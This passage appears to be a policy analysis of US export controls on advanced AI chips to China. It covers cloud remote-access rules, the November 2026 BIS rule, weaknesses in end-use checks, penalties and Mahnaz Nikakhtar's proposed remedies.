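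The figure can also make licensed trade look smaller than it is. Nikakhtar says that an exporter may value a controlled program at $1 when it comes with an uncontrolled gaming computer. Some of the transfers that worry her barely appear in trade statistics. Technology that a company publishes generally falls outside the EAR, so a company could get around the controls by posting sensitive designs online, even temporarily. She would require a license before anyone published the most sensitive technology. That would seriously restrict speech, and American courts would probably be suspicious of it.

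A better test would measure how much of each sensitive product went to China without a license. The government has much of the data, because exporters electronically file a description of each shipment with its control classification, recipient and any license number. Nikakhtar proposed that Congress get these records regularly, including those for exports that needed no license. Someone would still have to read the descriptions, since a new and dangerous technology can have the same EAR99 classification as ordinary goods such as chairs. But Congress would learn far more from the results than from the 0.7% figure.

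### Renting chips instead of buying them

BIS traditionally treated an export as the transfer of hardware, software code or technical knowledge. If a company in Shanghai rents a chip in Jakarta, the chip stays in Indonesia and the company receives only the results of its calculations. On this reasoning, BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and repeated that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

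This interpretation became much more important once China could no longer freely buy the best chips. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warned in *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* that Chinese firms might turn to foreign clouds if the chips available in China fell far enough behind, and firms have since done so. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI systems for finance and science, Tan reports. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. All of this was legal. Renting chips inside the United States was also legal, but Tan thinks Chinese companies prefer other countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily in the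 United States.

Nikakhtar does not appear to have taken a public position on remote access. Her 2023 House statement does not mention it, and no later statement by her on the subject has been found. The alert from her law firm explains the rules but is not evidence of her views. Remote access fits her general complaint that the rules are too narrow, but other people made the proposals to restrict it.

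The main proposal in Congress is the Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York. It would extend BIS's authority to the remote use of controlled chips in data centers abroad or in the United States. BIS could then require cloud companies to check their customers, and penalize companies that didn't. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. In mid-November, Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) still described it only as having passed the House. An earlier version stalled in the Senate, and this one will lapse unless it becomes law before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

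### The November 2026 rule

BIS acted without waiting for the bill. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on November 16 and effective three days later, still regulates the movement of chips, not their rental. A company now needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows the center will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. A data center that starts serving such customers later needs a license at that point. Data centers that already served them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

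"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. That is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s, going by Nvidia's published specifications. Tencent's 15,000 B200s would be about 45 times the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data center or to several that operate as one. A Chinese company could therefore rent smaller amounts from several unconnected providers, although training one large model across them would be harder.

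The rule also contains a limited version of what Nikakhtar asked for in 2023. Sellers cannot use the *de minimis* exemption when they know a chip is going to a prohibited data center use. Morrison Foerster calls this effectively a "see-through" provision, because the control still applies after someone builds the chip into a foreign product. BIS did not extend this principle to dual-use goods in general.

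A separate part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion unusually likely. The license requirement lets BIS examine a buyer before the chips leave, instead of looking for the chips afterwards. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements.

The rules leave two large gaps. The data center restrictions apply abroad, so Chinese companies may still be able to rent chips in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would address this. BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses products for shoppers or videos for social media users. ByteDance and Alibaba can use such systems, but the same chips can also train other AI models. A data center operator would have to look at what its customers run to tell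 the two uses apart, and Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they do not look.

### The case against cloud controls

Tan, writing six months before the rule, thought some restriction on cloud access would eventually be necessary but took the objections seriously. One is that the United States has leverage while Chinese companies rely on rented American chips, because it can threaten to cut them off. Carrying out the threat would use up that leverage, give the companies more reason to switch to Chinese chips, and give Beijing more reason to retaliate. China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS released the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

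Renting has an advantage over smuggling because access can be cut off later, while nobody in Washington can switch off a smuggled chip in Shenzhen. But a Chinese company that finishes training a model before the cutoff keeps the model.

Tan also points to the intelligence value of these rentals. American surveillance law allows the government to collect information about foreigners from US cloud providers, so Chinese customers could reveal what they are building. This is a reason to tolerate rentals from American companies, but a much weaker reason to tolerate rentals from independent Japanese or Indonesian providers, which are the rentals the November rule mainly affects.

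The objection about scale has weakened. Tan points out that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train one. But Tencent's deal was more than six times as large, and Alibaba and ByteDance were already using Southeast Asian data centers to help train their best models.

The burden on other countries is harder to dismiss. Southeast Asian governments want data centers, and foreign operators must now investigate their customers on behalf of the United States. Some operators may buy Chinese chips to avoid this work, although China currently has few to export. Chinese customers can use shell companies to hide their identity or virtual private networks to disguise their location. Careful operators are the most likely to detect this, so these customers can look for less careful ones.

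## Can BIS detect and punish violations, and would Nikakhtar's remedies help?

BIS has closed several gaps in the chip rules since 2022, which gives it more rules to enforce. It learns what happened to an export mainly through end-use checks, which Nikakhtar thinks barely work in China.

### How an end-use check works

BIS can visit a buyer before it approves a license or after the goods ship. In fiscal year 2025 it completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, only 54 of them before shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

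Analysts choose which deliveries to check after shipment by reviewing shipping records, licenses and intelligence reports for signs of risk. They ask an export control officer, usually one based at a US embassy or consulate, to visit the buyer. The officer tries to establish whether the company is genuine, received the goods and still has them. An analyst then rates the check "favorable" if the officer found no violation, "unfavorable" if there were signs of one, or "unverified" if the officer could not tell, perhaps because the company refused access. About a quarter of checks are rated unfavorable or unverified, according to *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia’s War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. After either of these ratings, analysts should put the company on an internal watch list so that its next license application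 gets a closer look. BIS may also investigate the company or add it to the Entity List.

Checks in China face extra restrictions. Nikakhtar told the Senate in 2022 that American officials must first notify the Chinese government and get its permission. This often takes weeks, which she said gives ample time to tamper with a company's records. A January 2024 review of BIS by the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee described the classified 2004 agreement governing these checks. BIS has 180 days after a shipment to request a check in China, compared with up to five years elsewhere, and the wait for the check can exceed 100 days. Between 2016 and 2021, officers in China made an average of 55 checks a year, while roughly 4,000 licenses were active there.

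### Would refusing licenses produce better checks?

In 2023 Nikakhtar told the House that an end-use check in China lasts only a few hours and that the government closely controls it. She pointed out that China's commerce ministry lets other Commerce Department officials carry out full audits in tariff cases, and she concluded that the ministry must be hiding export violations. Another possible explanation is that Chinese companies have more reason to cooperate with tariff audits. An exporter that cooperates may get a lower tariff and can expect a higher one if it refuses, while a company gains little from an end-use check and risks getting into trouble. This explanation partly supports her case, because it suggests that Beijing would allow better checks if refusing them had worse consequences.

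Her main remedy would penalize China heavily for refusing full checks. BIS would license no sensitive exports to China until its officers could carry out full checks as often as they liked and it was satisfied that diversion had stopped. China could meet the first condition by changing its policy. The second would be much harder to meet because BIS would need evidence that diversion was not happening, so the ban might never end. In 2022 she had proposed a milder fallback, a presumption of denial while checks remained inadequate. She also wants BIS to train its officers in forensic auditing and to publish its check reports with business secrets removed, so that outsiders could challenge what companies told inspectors.

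BIS was already using a smaller version of this pressure when she testified. Axelrod (2023), in *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part II*, described a policy he had introduced in October 2022 as head of export enforcement. The policy gives a foreign government 60 days to allow a check. After that, BIS may put the company on its Unverified List, a public list of firms whose reliability it could not confirm. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS may move the company to the Entity List. China had allowed no checks for more than two years before the policy, and BIS completed over 130 there in the year after.

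This is good evidence that Beijing responds when Chinese companies stand to lose American goods. It also suggests that Nikakhtar's total ban may be more than BIS needs, since a threat to individual companies was enough to restart the visits. But Axelrod's figure doesn't measure the quality of the visits, which was her complaint. If they were still short and supervised, officers could miss the same violations on all 130. BIS could apply the same deadlines to access, so that a visit counted only if the officer saw the company's records.

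### What did the Inspector General find?

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covers the 642 post-shipment checks that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The annual number fell to 62 in 2022, rose to 238 in 2023 and fell to 174 in 2024.

The auditors noted that BIS checks less than 1% of the items exported there each year. The actual share is far lower. In 2024 BIS made 174 checks for nearly 1.8 million exports, or about one in 10,000. Most of those exports needed no license, so it is fairer to compare checks with active licenses. The House committee's figures work out to about one check a year for every 73 licenses. Even a sample that small could catch many violations if BIS chose it well, but this audit did not examine how BIS chooses what to check.

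The audit found 99 approved checks whose files were still open months or years later. Officers had never carried out 23 of those checks, which concerned goods worth $1.75 million. The other 76 files were past BIS's deadlines of five or ten days for submitting results, and half of those had been open for more than a year. As a result, staff had failed to put the Chinese parties from 13 checks with unfavorable results on the watch list or to open preliminary investigations after five checks. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. BIS's database cannot send reminders, so supervisors have to look through the files one by one.

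BIS accepted both of the auditors' recommendations but rejected their conclusion that it had not taken adequate action to enforce the controls. It argued that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement, which is fair, since an audit of unfinished checks cannot show that the other parts are failing too. Nikakhtar mainly blames Beijing for the weak checks, but the auditors traced the lapses they found to poor supervision inside BIS, so better access in China would not have fixed them.

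### Chips with no record of going to China

An end-use check starts from an export record. In the Super Micro case, the records listed a company in Southeast Asia, so an officer in China would have had no reason to look for the servers and no address to visit. More checks inside China would help BIS find licensed goods that a Chinese buyer had passed on, but they would miss most chips that smugglers divert before they reach China.

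Those chips are easier to find along the route, where BIS has few people. In 2024 it had 11 export control officers abroad, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. They were based in nine places, including Singapore, Taiwan and Hong Kong but not Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia. Each officer also covers nearby countries. BIS sends teams of two agents to countries that no officer covers, but it can visit each one only every two or three years. A team typically makes 25 to 30 checks in a week.

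Smugglers can change routes much faster than that, as the trade with Russia shows. Four American chipmakers together exported nearly 12 times as much to Armenia in 2023 as in 2021. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023 combined, BIS made five checks in Armenia related to diversion to Russia, and none in neighboring Georgia.

Even an inspector who visits the right warehouse can be fooled by dummy servers, like those meant to deceive inspectors in the Super Micro case. Nikakhtar's proposal for forensic training may therefore be more useful in Southeast Asia than in China, where officers get so little time. An inspector who knows how to audit a business might ask for the electricity bills instead of just counting machines, because thousands of dummy servers would use hardly any power.

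### Who would do the extra work?

Nikakhtar concedes that BIS lacks the resources to identify every affiliate of every listed company, and she would make exporters do much of that work. Her approach depends on exporters doing it carefully. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments all fell short of BIS's recommended compliance practices, which are voluntary. From fiscal year 2022 to May 2024, BIS reviewed the compliance programs of only four semiconductor-related companies, and none of these large firms was among them. BIS can also punish a company for a "knowing" violation if the company was aware of a high probability of a violation, but officials told the subcommittee that they had never brought a case on that basis. If BIS rarely inspects exporters, new duties will mostly burden the careful ones.

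The Senate staff put much of the blame on Congress. BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2024. Its funding for export controls had barely grown since 2010 after inflation, while its licensing workload had doubled since 2012. Its main computer systems dated from 2006. Staff could search the licensing database for only one company at a time, and a search for "Incorporated" might miss a record that contained "Inc." BIS told the subcommittee that it needed about $75 million more a year, plus a one-time $100 million for technology.

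The House Foreign Affairs Committee's majority was less sympathetic, complaining that BIS had not used its existing money to hire people with the right skills. A former official told them that BIS had only one employee proficient in Mandarin when the official worked there. The majority suggested charging fees for some licenses to help pay for enforcement. The workload has since eased a little, to about 30,500 applications in 2025. BIS has also described a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff in 2026, without giving a number.

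In her 2022 and 2023 statements to Congress, Nikakhtar asks for neither a larger BIS budget nor higher fines. The missing budget request is a weakness in her program, because much of it would add to BIS's work. The agency would have to assess public nominations for the Entity List, publish its inspection reports and write plain descriptions of every control. Kevin Wolf, a trade lawyer who ran BIS's licensing arm under President Obama, did ask for more resources at the May 2023 hearing where she gave her 2023 statement, as he recalls in *Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the US-China Playing Field* (Wolf 2024).

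### Are the penalties large enough?

The law caps civil penalties at $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. For a large chip sale, the second limit applies. Criminal penalties include prison, and the Super Micro defendants face up to 20 years.

BIS reports about $324 million in penalties for 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. The 2025 total consists of $108 million in civil penalties and $216 million in criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution. The increase is less impressive than it looks, because a single $95 million penalty against the chip-design software company Cadence made up most of the civil total, and 2024 was a low starting point. In 2023, BIS had fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for selling to Huawei. The 65 criminal convictions that BIS counts for fiscal year 2025 are also a poor measure of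 chip enforcement, because they include gun smuggling to Mexico and a heroin and fentanyl case.

A better measure is the penalty relative to the sale. Seagate illegally sold Huawei more than $1 billion worth of goods, so it paid less than 30 cents for each dollar of sales, and BIS gave it five years to pay. Some observers told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that such a fine might encourage companies to take the risk. BIS was tougher in February 2026, when it fined Applied Materials $252 million for exporting chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List. BIS described the fine as the legal maximum, which implies sales of about $126 million.

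*Illustration, with invented figures.* A dealer buys servers for $10 million and sells them in China for $15 million, a profit of $5 million. The maximum civil fine, at twice the $10 million purchase price, is $20 million. If *p* is the chance of having to pay it, the dealer's expected profit is:

$5 million − (*p* × $20 million)

With a 10% chance of being fined, the dealer can still expect to make $3 million. The expected profit falls to zero at a 25% chance, or at 50% if the servers sell for $20 million. If the fine were only 30% of the purchase price, or $3 million, the dealer would make a profit even if BIS imposed it every time.

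Epoch AI's central assumption is that known cases make up about 25% of diversion, and many of those cases have not led to a fine. On these numbers, smuggling is profitable, but the calculation leaves out seized goods and prison. Prison probably worries a smuggler more than a fine on a shell company with no money. Higher fines would do more to deter companies like Seagate, which have assets to lose, than smugglers, for whom the chance of getting caught matters more.

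The House committee would also make criminal cases easier to win. Prosecutors now have to prove that a violation was willful, a standard the committee's majority called "nearly insurmountable". A lower standard might help prosecutors convict executives who avoid asking questions. It could also expose exporters to prison for honest mistakes, under rules that officials have disagreed about.

### What would a presumption of denial cost?

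The House committee's majority thought that denying licenses would cost very little. The United States sent China only $1.5 billion worth of licensed goods in 2021, about 1% of its exports there. But BIS approved $100 billion worth of licenses for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC in the six months from November 2020 to April 2021, according to the majority's review. Lost sales would probably be more than $1.5 billion, but they would be far below $100 billion, because companies may never make all the sales that a license allows and some licenses cover foreign-made goods that do not count as American exports.

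Nikakhtar expects other markets to make up for the lost revenue, although she admits that building supply chains outside China will take time. She also warns that cheap Chinese chips could ruin American makers of older chips, and says that revenue from older chips pays for research on advanced ones. Revenue from China can pay for research too, so losing it would do some damage until companies found other customers.

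Wolf accepts that the United States sometimes has to act alone. But he argues that controls which other producing countries don't share eventually become "ineffective and counterproductive", because they give American companies and their foreign competitors a reason to develop technology outside the United States, without American parts or know-how. Nikakhtar argued that companies would not leave the United States, citing Europe's energy crisis, threats from China and North Korea in Asia, and a lack of skilled workers elsewhere. These are good reasons to doubt that Nvidia would move its headquarters, but they don't really answer Wolf, because an American company can stay in California and do its sensitive engineering abroad, and a Japanese competitor doesn't have to move at all.

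She is more persuasive about foreign substitutes. When buyers can get something similar from another country, BIS tends to leave a technology uncontrolled or approve its export. Nikakhtar points out that the foreign company may not be willing to sell, or its product may be worse. Either way, an American refusal still sets the buyer back. She wants BIS to publish its product comparisons every quarter, which would let outsiders test the argument case by case.

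The answer probably differs by product. China has few good substitutes for the best AI chips, so denying it those chips could work for some time. Chipmaking equipment is harder to deny because Dutch and Japanese companies also make it, and BIS acknowledges that allied controls on it still don't match American ones. Wolf would spend much more time and political capital on persuading allies, but Nikakhtar thinks Washington has already lost too much time waiting for them. Both are partly guessing, because BIS, according to Wolf, lacks the resources to evaluate most of its controls properly. He wants Congress to fund an office to do it.

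### The House committee's proposals

The House review cites Nikakhtar on several subjects, including her view that BIS sees itself as an agency for promoting exports. Many of the review's recommendations resemble hers.

| Issue | Nikakhtar, 2023 | House committee majority, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses for China | Presumption of denial for sensitive technology | "Policy of denial" for items controlled for national security |
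| End-use checks in China | No sensitive licenses until checks are unrestricted | Renegotiate the 2004 agreement or restrict exports further |
| Affiliates of listed companies | Cover those with a 5% stake or looser ties | Cover the whole corporate network, or at least companies 50% owned |
| License disputes | One vote per agency, with the National Security Council breaking ties | Majority vote in the committee that first hears disputes |
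| Funding and prosecution | No proposal | License fees and a lower standard for criminal cases |

The overlap does not show that her testimony shaped the review. Steve Coonen, a former Pentagon export control official, also recommended a presumption of denial, and the committee's staff interviewed other current and former officials. The committee went further than she did on funding enforcement and prosecuting violators, and it was more flexible about end-use checks.

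### Licensing the H200

Since 2025, licensing policy has moved toward Nikakhtar's position for some Chinese buyers and away from it for others. BIS says it granted only 16 new licenses for companies on the Entity List in the last three quarters of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under the Biden administration. It says all 16 were for unusual situations, such as closing down operations in a sanctioned country. But the January 2026 rule made other Chinese buyers eligible for chips as powerful as the H200, which Nikakhtar's presumption of denial would normally keep from them.

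One reasonable argument for these licenses is that a legal sale gives BIS a named buyer and a delivery to check, which smuggling does not. Legal supply could also lower black-market prices and smugglers' profits.

Some of the license conditions are hard to enforce because they have to be met inside China. Testing in the United States can confirm how powerful a chip is before it leaves, and BIS can use shipping records to enforce the limit on quantity. But BIS needs the Chinese government's permission to check whether the customer is following the promised security procedures. Nikakhtar would refuse the licenses until that changed. BIS could instead require a full inspection of a buyer's previous delivery before granting each new H200 license. The same kind of pressure restarted the checks in 2022, and American companies would lose the sales only if China refused to let the inspectors in.
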